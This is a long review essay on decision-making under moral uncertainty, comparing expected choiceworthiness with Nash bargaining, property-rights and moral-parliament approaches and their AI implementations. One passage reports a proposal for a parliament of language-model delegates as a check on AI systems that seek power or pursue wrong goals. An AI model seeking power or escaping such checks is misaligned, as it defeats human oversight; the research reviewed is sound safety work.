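Bargaining doesn't entirely escape the problem of exchange rates. Near the option it selects, the Nash rule behaves like MEC with each theory's points weighted by its credence divided by its gain over the disagreement point. In the last example, theory 1's weight is 0.99/100 = 0.0099 and theory 2's is 0.01/1 = 0.01, which is why theory 2 narrowly wins. A designer who sets the disagreement point therefore affects how much welfare and rights each count, even though she doesn't have to compare them.

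Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the bargaining rule give satisfactory results. This is reasonable for one person testing a theory against her own judgement, but two developers who disagree about which results are satisfactory will, for the same reasons, choose different disagreement points.

### Why the rule favours compromise

Taking the logarithm of the weighted product doesn't change which option comes first, and it turns the product into a sum:

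*p*₁ log(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁) + *p*₂ log(*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂).

The Nash rule therefore maximises the expected logarithm of the gain. Going from 1 to 2 adds as much to the logarithm as going from 2 to 4, so an extra point counts for more on a theory whose gain is small. This makes the rule averse to moral risk, in that it ranks an option that is fairly good on every theory above one that is excellent on one theory and poor on another.

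Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two acts, two equally likely theories and a coin toss. The first act scores 2 or 1 on each theory, depending on how the coin lands, so it averages 1.5 on both. The second act scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the other however the coin lands. MEC is indifferent between them, since both average 1.5 overall. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the rule prefers the first act. (The paper gives 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of those products.)

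Moral risk aversion explains why the Nash rule can recommend splitting a donation. In the budget case, if a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on the other, MEC gives everything to A, because each pound adds 0.6 in expectation if it goes to A and 0.4 if it goes to B. MEC recommends a split only in special circumstances, such as when each further pound to a charity does less good than the last. The Nash rule splits the fund 60 to 40 without any such assumption. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that many donors feel a strong pull towards splitting, which seems to count in the Nash rule's favour.

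Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the appeal of splitting donations doesn't favor the bargaining rule, because the rule ranks a weighted coin flip equally with a split. If the agent gives the whole fund to A with a probability of 60% and to B otherwise, the average share is 0.6 on theory 1 and 0.4 on theory 2, the same as if it had split the money. The rule hedges against following the wrong theory but gives no weight to the risk that a charity gets nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. They infer that MEC handles these cases better, because either additional money has diminishing value, in which case MEC can also recommend a split, or splitting isn't better.

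One defence of the coin is that if thousands of donors each tossed one, their combined donations would split close to 60 to 40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a coordination problem among donors, not the problem facing one uncertain person. Their reply is weaker for an AI agent that allocates thousands of similar budgets, because its coin tosses would average out in the same way.

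In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC because of the coin flip and the bargaining rule's sensitivity to how decisions are grouped. But in the abstract of the version later published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, they call it an open question whether bargaining or MEC with scores normalised by their spread is better.

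### Giving each theory its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues are more optimistic about bargaining and give a different account of what happens without a deal. Their Moral Marketplace Theory treats each moral theory as the owner of part of the decision-maker's resources, so a theory with a credence of 0.6 owns 60% of the money. If delegates can't find a deal that both sides prefer, each spends her share as her own theory recommends. Credences already determine how much each theory owns, so the formula for choosing between deals is the unweighted Nash product. Co-author Michael Plant had sketched the approach informally three years earlier in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), where he admits that a designer can adjust the bargaining metaphor to get different outcomes and adds that one would want a rationale for each adjustment.

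In the simplest cases the bargaining theory recommends a proportional split, but it departs from one when the delegates would otherwise work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her savings that go to each, her choice scores 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on total utilitarianism and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on anti-natalism. Splitting the money equally between fertility treatment and contraception scores 0 on both theories, because the effects cancel out. Giving it all to bed nets scores 3 on both, and the Nash rule selects that deal.

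A change in credence shifts the deal. If Jane has 0.6 credence in total utilitarianism, the scores without a deal are 2 and −2, and the formula gives about 88% of her money to bed nets and 12% to fertility treatment. When money divides this easily, two theories whose projects cancel out can always gain from a trade. If one theory had £1,000 and the other only £1, both would gain if each diverted £1 to the charity they both like. This counts against Plant's suggestion that the richer theory might not bother to make a deal in that case.

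Many choices involve nothing that theories can own shares of. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. Delegates can make deals before the draw. In one example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Peter Singer's utilitarianism gives all the animals equal status, while Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

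If the two views are equally credible, the lottery is worth (10 + 20)/2 = 15 on Singer's and (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both delegates agree to it. (Kaczmarek and colleagues put these last figures at 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of animals, but the delegates would agree either way.)

Sometimes no deal is available. If someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it, the lottery gives a 10% chance of killing him. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to do whatever the lottery is most likely to select, so she would not push him. That avoids randomising but leaves the smaller party with nothing when the delegates can't agree, as in Newberry and Ord's version of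 the parliament. The co-authors disagree about whether to randomise even though they defend the same approach to moral uncertainty, so this dispute isn't simply a moral one.

### Cautious theories and the property-rights view

Harry Lloyd, the third co-author, had taken the idea further on his own. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, he objects that the weighted Nash rule can penalise a theory for being cautious. A banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If a fraction *h* of her donations goes to health, the health theory's score is √*h* and the other theory's is 1 − *h*. The square root makes the health theory averse to factual risk. On this theory, 36% of the money for certain is as good as a 60% chance of all of it and a 40% chance of none.

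If the disagreement point is a random dictator, the health theory's delegate accepts half the money to avoid the lottery. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, health gets only 43%, calculated from the formula. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. Its supporters have a reason to object that comes directly from the content of their theory.

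If each theory owns its share, health gets 60% whatever its attitude to risk. When delegates do trade, Lloyd replaces the Nash rule with one he calls Position Maximin. It applies only to undominated deals that every delegate likes at least as much as no deal. Each delegate's score for a deal is the fraction of these deals that the delegate likes no better than it. The rule selects the deal whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three delegates rank the deals, from best to worst, X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. Y scores 2/3, 2/3 and 1, while X and Z each have a lowest score of 1/3, so Y wins. Unlike the Nash rule, Position Maximin can handle theories that don't average over risks.

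Counting deals lets slight variants of an option change the result. The example could also include two variants of X, which the first delegate likes slightly less than X and the other two like slightly more. If all three still rank the variants next to X, the lowest fraction for Y falls to 2/5, and the variant that the second and third delegates prefer wins with 3/5. When the deals form a continuous range, the fractions depend on how one measures the resource. Lloyd has to assume, for example, that measuring working time in hours is correct and measuring it in hours squared is not. That assumption seems safe for hours and money, but it is less obvious how to measure degrees of privacy or risk.

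Lloyd also has to defend ignoring comparisons of value between theories. If someone's credence moves from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much, his approach gives the same recommendation as before. He replies that such comparisons are impossible. MacAskill and colleagues had claimed that humans-only and all-species utilitarianism obviously give a human life the same value. Lloyd answers that one could just as well say a human life matters more on the humans-only theory, because nothing else matters on it. Bargaining loses nothing by ignoring these comparisons if he is right, but otherwise it leaves out information that should affect the decision.

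### Does confidence entitle a theory to resources?

A more basic difficulty with proportional bargaining is that it assumes its conclusion. It starts by giving a theory with 60% of the credence 60% of the money, then recommends a 60–40 split when there is nothing to trade. Someone who doubts that donors should split their money by credence will also doubt that theories should own it by credence. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, by contrast, credence sets a theory's bargaining power, and whether the money is divided in proportion depends on the other details of the case.

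Kaczmarek and colleagues offer some support for the premise. They find it intuitive and report that large philanthropists appear to divide billions of dollars in roughly this way, though this practice shows only that the intuition is common. They also compare the arrangement to a market, where people bargain from what they already own. But a moral theory has only what the designer assigns to it.

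People also split their resources when they have no good reason to. Lloyd describes savers who put four fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks when offered the reverse. He acknowledges that this looks like a bias but says his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better. He argues that someone who bets repeatedly on a die has a reason to maximise the average, because they can expect good and bad luck to even out over many rolls, whereas a false moral theory is false every time. That weakens one argument for MEC, but it doesn't show that we should instead divide the money in proportion to credence.

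The premise also has predictable losers. In one of Plant's examples, someone has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, on which money spent on existential risk does hundreds of times as much good as money spent on poverty, and 40% credence in a view that prioritizes poverty. MEC gives everything to existential risk, and Plant says it would do so even if her credence in total utilitarianism were 1%. Proportional bargaining gives 40% to poverty. Plant and his co-authors consider this an advantage because it prevents fanaticism, but a convinced total utilitarian will object that some people may never live as a result.

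The approach also limits how much morality can demand. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who could spend his savings on a car or on bed nets. He has some credence in Singer's view that he must give the money away, and the rest in a common-sense view that permits either choice. Only giving is certain to be permissible, so some approaches, including MEC, favor giving it all. In the marketplace, the common-sense delegate is indifferent and the Singer delegate has nothing to offer him, so they don't trade. With 10% credence in Singer's view, George must give 10% of the money and may do as he likes with the rest. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this "a neat compromise". Singer's followers have a moral reason to disagree without knowing anything else about George, because they think he must give all the money away.

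### Sums, products and contractualism

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) calls adding scores utilitarian and multiplying gains (the Nash product) contractualist, because contractualists base morality on what people could agree to. It compares the choice between them to a dispute in political philosophy between John Rawls and John Harsanyi, who both asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls concluded that they would make the worst-off as well off as possible, and Harsanyi that they would maximise the average. The Nash product falls between these positions, since it gives more weight to those with less, but maximising it sometimes means a loss to the worst-off.

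Moore and colleagues tested which rule fits people's judgements. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to pick the "best compromise". The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years of life. In one scenario, one proposal saves the first group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The first proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

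The study had four conditions with 102 participants each. Some participants saw only numbers. Others also saw an area chart designed to represent the sum, a volume chart designed to represent the product, or both. The table gives participants' answers in scenarios where the two rules gave different results.

| Charts shown | Chose the Nash product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
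| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |

Random guessing would give each option a third of the answers. Participants clearly preferred the product, and the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, didn't weaken that preference. The task was hard without charts. When both rules favoured the same option, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) picked it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts. People also preferred the Nash product to Rawls's rule and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

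This is good evidence about how Americans think limited benefits should be divided among groups, but weaker evidence about moral uncertainty. The groups were made up of people, who can be treated unfairly, and the question asked for a compromise, which may have steered participants away from the highest total. Moore and colleagues also kept the disagreement point fixed. If every group's visits would cost $30 more without a deal, the gains from the unequal proposal would be 31, 131 and 131, and those from the equal one would be 81 each. The products are 531,991 and 531,441, so the Nash rule would narrowly switch to the unequal proposal. The participants may have preferred equal shares, a preference that the Nash rule matches only when the disagreement point is close to zero.

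The two rules often agree. Moore and colleagues applied both to a large collection of everyday dilemmas, each listed with the values for and against an action, and the rules gave different verdicts in 15% of cases. In data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, the rules differed in 0.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues call these figures rough estimates because they depend heavily on how one turns each dilemma into numbers. Even so, the choice of rule probably matters in a minority of decisions.

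Even when the choice does matter, it doesn't necessarily revive the dispute between utilitarians and contractualists. MEC adds up the scores of every theory, including those on which welfare counts for nothing. In the original hospital case, the agent refuses under MEC, contrary to the welfare theory. A utilitarian with some doubts about utilitarianism can prefer the Nash rule because she doesn't believe theories share a scale. A contractualist can prefer MEC because he thinks moral uncertainty should work like any other uncertainty, and because theories, unlike people, can't be party to an agreement.

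The connection is much closer if the delegates represent a population. A designer who polls the hospital's patients and assigns seats according to their views is deciding how to treat people who disagree. Adding up their scores means that a few patients with a great deal at stake can determine the result, while multiplying their gains gives priority to those who would gain least from a deal. Utilitarians and contractualists have argued about that choice since long before anyone proposed a moral parliament.

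## Deciding which choices are settled together, and when

Delegates can bargain only over what is on the agenda, and somebody has to decide what goes on it. Newberry and Ord point out that Kira could convene her parliament for a single meal, for her dinners in general, or just once to settle every choice she will ever face. They recommend using common sense, which means convening it when the moral stakes aren't trivial and the options are fairly well defined. The agenda is more than a matter of convenience, because the same delegates, with the same credences and bargaining rule, can reach different verdicts depending on which choices they settle together.

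### Two choices, one bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has two unrelated decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to work that reduces the risk of human extinction or to local support for homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, on which killing one is slightly better than letting two die and funding extinction-risk work is much better than supporting the homeless. She has 50% credence in a common-sense theory, on which killing one is much worse than letting two die and supporting the homeless is slightly better than funding extinction-risk work. The table gives the total utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

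| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny settles the decisions separately, she tosses a fair coin for each under the Nash rule, which picks the highest product of gains. The size of the stakes makes no difference, because with only two options in each decision the delegates have nothing to offer each other. Each theory's expected score is 0, but a quarter of the time Jenny kills one person and supports the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories.

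If she settles the decisions together, the rule selects letting two die and funding extinction-risk work, which scores 9 on both theories. Compared with the coin tosses, the utilitarian delegates lose 0.5 by giving up their half chance of the killing and gain 9.5 by getting the extinction-risk work for certain. The common-sense delegates lose and gain the same amounts on the opposite decisions. As in the hospital trade over the screening programme, each group gives way on the decision it cares about less. The deal doesn't depend on equal credences either. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the rule selects the same deal at any credence in total utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95.

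Bundling does this only when each side needs the other's agreement. If 60 of 100 delegates were utilitarians and a simple majority decided, the utilitarians would win both decisions whether or not Jenny bundled them.

MEC gives the same answer whether the decisions are settled separately or together, provided that the theories' scores stay on one scale and neither decision affects the value of the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this in its favour. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that MEC has the same problem when it first rescales the theories' scores to give them equal influence. Suppose Jenny's credence in total utilitarianism is 0.6 and she rescales both theories' scores to equal ranges. If she rescales for each decision separately, the more credible theory wins both times, so she kills one person and funds extinction-risk work. If she rescales for the four combinations together,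 the theories' ranges are already equal and the compromise wins by 9 to 2. So only someone who thinks there is a fixed exchange rate between the theories can claim this advantage for MEC.

### When a third choice joins the agenda

A larger agenda does not always give better results, because adding another decision can undo this sensible-looking compromise. Suppose Jenny must also choose between killing fifty people and letting fifty-one others die. On total utilitarianism, killing the fifty is worth 1 point, as killing the one is, because each saves one life on balance. On the common-sense theory, if refusing to kill one person is worth 19 points, refusing to kill fifty is worth 950. The table is a computed illustration, not an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, and it measures gains from each theory's worst outcome. Jenny funds extinction-risk work in both rows.

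| What Jenny does | Gain, total utilitarianism | Gain, common sense | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills nobody | 19 | 969 | 18,411 |
| Kills the one but not the fifty | 20 | 950 | 19,000 |

The Nash rule now selects killing the one, and would also do so with a random dictator as the disagreement point. The common-sense delegates gain so much from sparing the fifty that another 19 points would increase their gain by only 2%, while losing 1 point would reduce the utilitarian delegates' gain by 5%.

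The common-sense delegates have no complaint if only the scores count, because if Jenny had settled the third decision separately, a coin toss would have decided whether she killed fifty people. But many people who think killing is much worse than letting die also think that one may not agree to a killing in order to prevent others. They would object to putting the two decisions on one agenda at all, and their reason would be part of their moral theory. A designer could give the theory scores that rule out such a trade, but she would have to know in advance which trades its believers consider forbidden.

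Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable method should give much the same answer for many ways of dividing up a situation, because no small division is privileged. They call this small-world consistency, and the Nash rule violates it.

### Many small sittings or one large one

Voting has its own version of the problem. Newberry and Ord illustrate it with three equally credible theories.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
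|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

These rankings produced a cycle under equal say, with majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose an agent has A and somebody offers C in exchange for A plus a small fee. Two thirds of the delegates vote to accept. Two thirds then vote to pay to exchange C for B, and two thirds vote to pay to exchange B for A. The agent has A again but has paid three fees, which is worse on every theory than refusing the first offer.

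Newberry and Ord present the choice of how many decisions to settle together as a dilemma. If the parliament settles each narrow question separately, it can produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series, because delegates can't concede a minor question now in return for getting their way on a major one later. Bundling more decisions reduces the problem. Settling every decision in one sitting would remove it, but nobody could do that. Thirty yes-or-no decisions make more than a billion combinations, and most people can't list the next thirty moral decisions they will face.

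Their common-sense approach falls between these extremes, but it includes no reason for choosing that particular point. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a principle they call decisionism, on which the options on the agenda are the plans the agent can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide on any of her four combinations, so she should consider them together, let two die and fund extinction-risk work. She can't decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she needn't try. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what being able to decide on a plan involves.

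This is a better answer than common sense, because it justifies the size of the agenda without appealing to welfare or rights. But it has odd consequences. Jenny can decide on eight combinations about as easily as four, so when the third decision arises, decisionism and the Nash rule together imply that she should kill the one. It also makes the verdict depend on how far ahead the decision-maker can plan. An AI agent that could settle a year's decisions at once might have to act differently from its developer, even if they agreed about every fact and had the same credence in every theory.

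### Before or after the facts are known

Even a single sitting that covered every choice would have to happen at a particular time, and delegates make different deals when they know less. Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, drew a troubling conclusion from this about astronomical waste, the value lost if humanity never uses the resources of the universe.

Suppose the universe is equally likely to support an almost unlimited amount of computation, and so of life and thought, or only about 10¹²⁰ operations. To a total utilitarian, nearly everything at stake is in the larger universe, while an egoist who cares mostly about the near future has much the same at stake in either, so both could gain from a bet. In Wei Dai's example, the utilitarian pays the egoist $1 million if the universe turns out to be the smaller one and receives $100,000 if it is the larger. Delegates in a parliament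 could bet their votes in the same way.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the date. Two theories have equal credence, and without a deal each controls half of the agent's decisions. On total utilitarianism, full control is worth 1 in the small universe and 1,000 in the large one, while on the rival theory it is worth 1 in either. These figures follow from the Nash rule.

| When the delegates bargain | Utilitarian control, small universe | Utilitarian control, large universe | Expected score, total utilitarianism | Expected score, rival theory |
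|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they know the size | None | About 75% | About 375 | About 0.62 |
| After they know the size | 50% | 50% | About 250 | 0.5 |

Both groups expect to do better by making a deal early. But if the universe then turns out to be small, the utilitarian delegates have no say, even though the agent is as confident in their theory as before. Wei Dai took the smaller universe to be the best current guess, so a parliament that had made the deal would now be controlled by delegates who care little about astronomical waste. But no such parliament had ever met, and Wei Dai still cared about astronomical waste. The question was whether one should act as if the delegates had made the deal.

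Wei Dai saw a problem whether or not the delegates can make such trades. If they can't, the agent will sometimes choose one option when another is better according to every theory. If they can, the agent may have to ignore a theory it finds plausible because of a bargain nobody made. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai concedes that a total utilitarian might reject the argument, and suggests that they could instead look for sources of value outside our universe.

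The question came up again in a forum discussion begun by richard_ngo (2019), *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* Wei Dai called it "a central open problem in the moral parliament model" and found it strange that philosophers had written so little about it. John Maxwell proposed giving all the delegates the same discount rate, so that none cared less about the future than the others, but wondered whether the problem would come back in another form. It does, since the utilitarian delegates make the bet even in the simplified version above, which involves no discounting. They make it because their stakes grow with the size of the universe and their rivals' stakes don't.

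One could instead redo the bargain whenever the evidence changes. The property-rights approach, on which each theory owns a share of the agent's resources, can work this way. The designer asks what the delegates would have agreed to if the agent had always had its present evidence and credences. In the small universe, the utilitarian delegates would then keep their half. The same method handles changes of mind about ethics, so if the agent has largely given up a theory, that theory's delegates can't keep using votes they bought when it was more credible. Delegates who met only once would need a deal covering every way the agent's credences might later change.

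The drawback is that the delegates can no longer insure one another against uncertain facts. Both theories return to the lower scores in the second row of the table when judged before anyone knows the size of the universe. I don't think anyone has shown whether this loss is worth accepting.

Accepting that loss makes sense only if an agent is not bound by a bargain it never made, even one that everyone would once have welcomed. Wei Dai left open whether such a bargain is binding.

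### Who gains and who sets the agenda

When two theories bargain under a rule that requires both to consent, supporters of either theory usually have a reason to want more choices settled together. A utilitarian developer and a common-sense developer could both tell Jenny to settle her first two decisions together, so their disagreement about killing doesn't become a disagreement about which decisions to combine.

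With three theories and majority voting, settling choices together can change the outcome. Suppose a hospital agent's delegates are split equally among a welfare theory, a theory that prioritizes punishing crime, and a rights theory. One motion would release patients' records to researchers, and another would release them to the police.

| | Welfare | Punishment | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to researchers | +5 | −1 | −5 |
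| Release to police | −1 | +5 | −5 |
| Both | +4 | +4 | −10 |

If the delegates vote on each motion separately and make no deals, both fail by two to one. If they settle the motions together, the welfare and punishment delegates can trade votes and pass both. A theory that mostly forbids things is especially vulnerable to such trades, because its delegates may want nothing from the others except that they leave the records alone. A rights theorist can see this before she knows what the motions will be, so she has a moral reason to prefer separate votes. Requiring the consent of every theory's delegates would protect her, but it would also give her a veto if the agent releases nothing without a deal.

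Before the relevant facts are known, utilitarians and their rivals can both favour an early bargain. If they then learn that the universe is small, the utilitarians will want to bargain again and their rivals will want to enforce the old deal, so the moral disagreement returns in full. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on the timing while the facts are still unknown, but for many facts it is already too late.

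People with no seat in the parliament can also exploit the agenda. Suppose the delegates in the three-way cycle vote honestly, and the winner of the first vote faces the remaining option. A wins if the first vote is B against C, C wins if it is A against B, and B wins if it is A against C, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. In the original hospital case, a research group that wants the records should ask when the screening programme is off the agenda and the rights delegates have nothing to trade. It can do this without holding any view about welfare or rights.

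Settling each decision as it arrives lets whoever sends the requests control which choices are settled together and when, so it is not a neutral default. It also leaves open what counts as one decision. If the agent used a real lottery, a single draw on a thousand patients' records would release all of them or none, while a separate draw for each patient would release about 550.

A fixed timetable comes closer to neutrality. The agent could hold non-urgent requests until the end of the week and settle them together, under a rule its developers chose before they knew what the requests would be. Applicants would find it harder to get a request decided on its own, and the developers would know less about which theory a longer or shorter interval favoured. But the rights theorist would still object to vote trading, and a decision like Jenny's about whether to kill can't wait that long.

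## Building a moral parliament into an AI agent

Newberry and Ord could leave readers to imagine how the delegates would negotiate over Kira's dinner. A programmer has to build the delegates and a way to calculate how each theory evaluates each option. Some researchers have used language models to represent the theories. Others have written each theory as a reward function and trained small agents on several at once.

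### Delegates made of language models

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) propose a parliament as a check on language models that pursue the wrong goals. They share the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's worry that AI systems may learn to seek power, and they hope that a panel of moral delegates could review an AI's answers faster and more cheaply than people can. Each delegate represents one moral theory and consists of three models. A generator answers a moral question, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the theory.

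The answers travel in a circle. In one example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food, and the deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian modifier changes this to shares in proportion to people's stated calorie needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The equal shares disappear at the first edit, and the answer never returns to the deontologist. Once every answer has been round the circle, the system picks the one with the highest total

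*w*₁*s*₁(*A*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*A*) + *w*₃*s*₃(*A*),

where *w* is the credence in a theory and *s* is its evaluator's score for answer *A*.

The last step adds up credence-weighted scores, which is MEC on a shared scale from 0 to 1, even though Ouwerx and colleagues describe delegates who expect proportional chances voting and list MEC as a rival that is difficult to automate. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as 0 and 1 on each theory, which fixes the exchange rate between theories. Compromise comes in only through the modifiers' training. A modifier earns reward for fitting its own theory and for a high total score. It also gets a bonus for winning, but only if its own evaluator scores the answer above a threshold, which is meant to stop it becoming a "people pleaser". The designer also chooses this threshold, which determines how much a delegate may concede.

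Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed three chatbots 40 answers to moral questions, with scores that people had picked for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and then asked the chatbots to score 20 more. The squared errors added up to 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. Over 60 scores, that is a typical error of between 0.22 and 0.25 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1. Without the examples, and with only one score allowed for all three theories, the totals were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. The comparison isn't very informative, because one number can't match three different targets.

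The examples also contain moral judgements of their own. The answer that people may ethically eat meat despite the suffering of animals has a single entry in the table, with a score of 0.7 for utilitarianism, despite a long dispute about what utilitarians should say about animals. Peter Singer would put it far lower. Another answer, that one should always keep promises, appears twice with almost the same wording and scores 0.8 for virtue ethics the first time and 0.6 the second.

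### Theories with a budget of votes

Two years earlier, Ecoffet and Lehman had trained working agents in a much simpler world (*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, 2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate choiceworthiness function for each ethical theory. The designer sets the credence in each theory from her own beliefs or a survey.

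Their first method is Nash voting, which has little in common with the Nash bargaining solution beyond the name. Each theory starts an episode with the same budget. At every step it casts votes of any size for or against each action, which use up its budget. The system multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. During training, the theories compete until they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own votes.

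Ecoffet and Lehman tested the agents on trolley problems on a small grid. In the simplest, a trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian function counts everyone harmed, while the deontological function counts only people the agent harms. If *X* is very large, even a modest credence in utilitarianism seems enough to justify diverting the trolley. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, whatever the value of *X*. Each theory had only one decision to vote on, so it used all its votes however little was at stake. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the vote budget had to cover both, the theories learned to save votes if the first problem was minor, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to stakes.

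Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In a second problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Diverting it is the second-best option on both theories when *X* is above 2, but the agent almost never diverted it, because the more credible theory could exactly counter its rival's votes and secure the action it ranked highest. Compromises appeared only when neither theory had information during training about which opponent it was facing.

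Their second method removes the tactics by adapting MacAskill and colleagues' variance voting to a series of decisions:

vote = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *μ*(*s*)) / √(*σ*² + *ε*).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total choiceworthiness, under a given theory, of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the agent's usual policy. *μ*(*s*) is the mean of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the available actions. The variance *σ*² is now an average over all the situations the agent encounters, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

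The table applies the formula to the second trolley problem with *X* = 10 and equal credences. For simplicity, it measures the variance in this situation alone.

| | Push the man | Divert to two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Weighted total | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

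The compromise wins here at any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.23 and 0.88. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents behaved similarly, diverting the trolley when the credences were fairly close.

Averaging the variance over many situations makes the agent sensitive to stakes even when it has only two options, unlike in the hospital case. But the exchange rate between the theories now depends partly on the situations in training. In the simplest trolley problem, suppose the agent has equal credences and makes one choice per episode, and that diverting the trolley scores −1 under deontology and doing nothing scores 0. The agent then diverts the trolley when *X* − 1 is greater than the root-mean-square value of *X* − 1 in training. If *X* was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, that value is about 5.3, and the agent acts to save seven or more people. If *X* ranged from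 1 to 100, the value is about 57.3, and the agent lets as many as 58 people die, even though the theories and credences are the same. A programmer who picks the range of *X* probably doesn't think of it as a choice between welfare and rights.

An option nobody wants can have the same effect. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on the utilitarian function and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose this action, but in many situations adding it made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. In the simplified version with *X* between 1 and 10, adding doomsday to every episode raises the threshold for diverting the trolley from seven people to 33, so the agent never diverts it. The hopeless grant application changed Abdullah's decision in the same way. Nash voting did not have this problem.

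Ecoffet and Lehman also trained their agents under many different credences, so that a designer could change them later without retraining. She can also look up the credences at any time. She can't adjust the range of *X* afterwards in the same way, because its effect is already in the agent's estimate of the variance.

### Work since 2021

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe a later trend in reinforcement learning of training agents to be moral while sidelining moral philosophy, usually by letting people train them or give feedback. They point out that a standard reward is a single number, so an action can be good or bad in only one respect. An agent trained this way can explain a decision only by reporting that it maximised the reward.

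Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss an early 2016 system by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether it should bake people a cake or kill them. Its best policy is to ask first and then do whichever is right. Uncertainty didn't protect the agent from a bad list of candidates, because, as Knoks and Slavkovik object, the reward function makes killing three people the morally best act in one of the possible states.

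Other researchers have kept several theories but dropped the credences. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by priority. If utilitarianism ranks above an absolute ban on stealing, the agent follows the best utilitarian plan, and if the ban ranks higher, the agent doesn't steal. This removes the need for an exchange rate between theories, but the second theory only breaks ties left by the first, however plausible it is. Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot instead uses weights that vary with the situation. A priority ranking is at least easy to read, and a utilitarian and a believer in the ban would want opposite rankings.

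### Panels that debate

With language models, a designer can write a delegate's instructions in ordinary English. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a system called ADEPT, in which six AI personas make opening statements, reply to one another and then vote by secret ballot. The personas debated how an English health authority should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. They had four rules to choose from:

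- Reassess patients every 48 hours and move a ventilator if its user's prognosis worsens.
- Rank patients by prognosis and settle ties with a lottery weighted towards deprived areas and health workers.
- Allocate once by prognosis and never withdraw a ventilator to give it to someone else.
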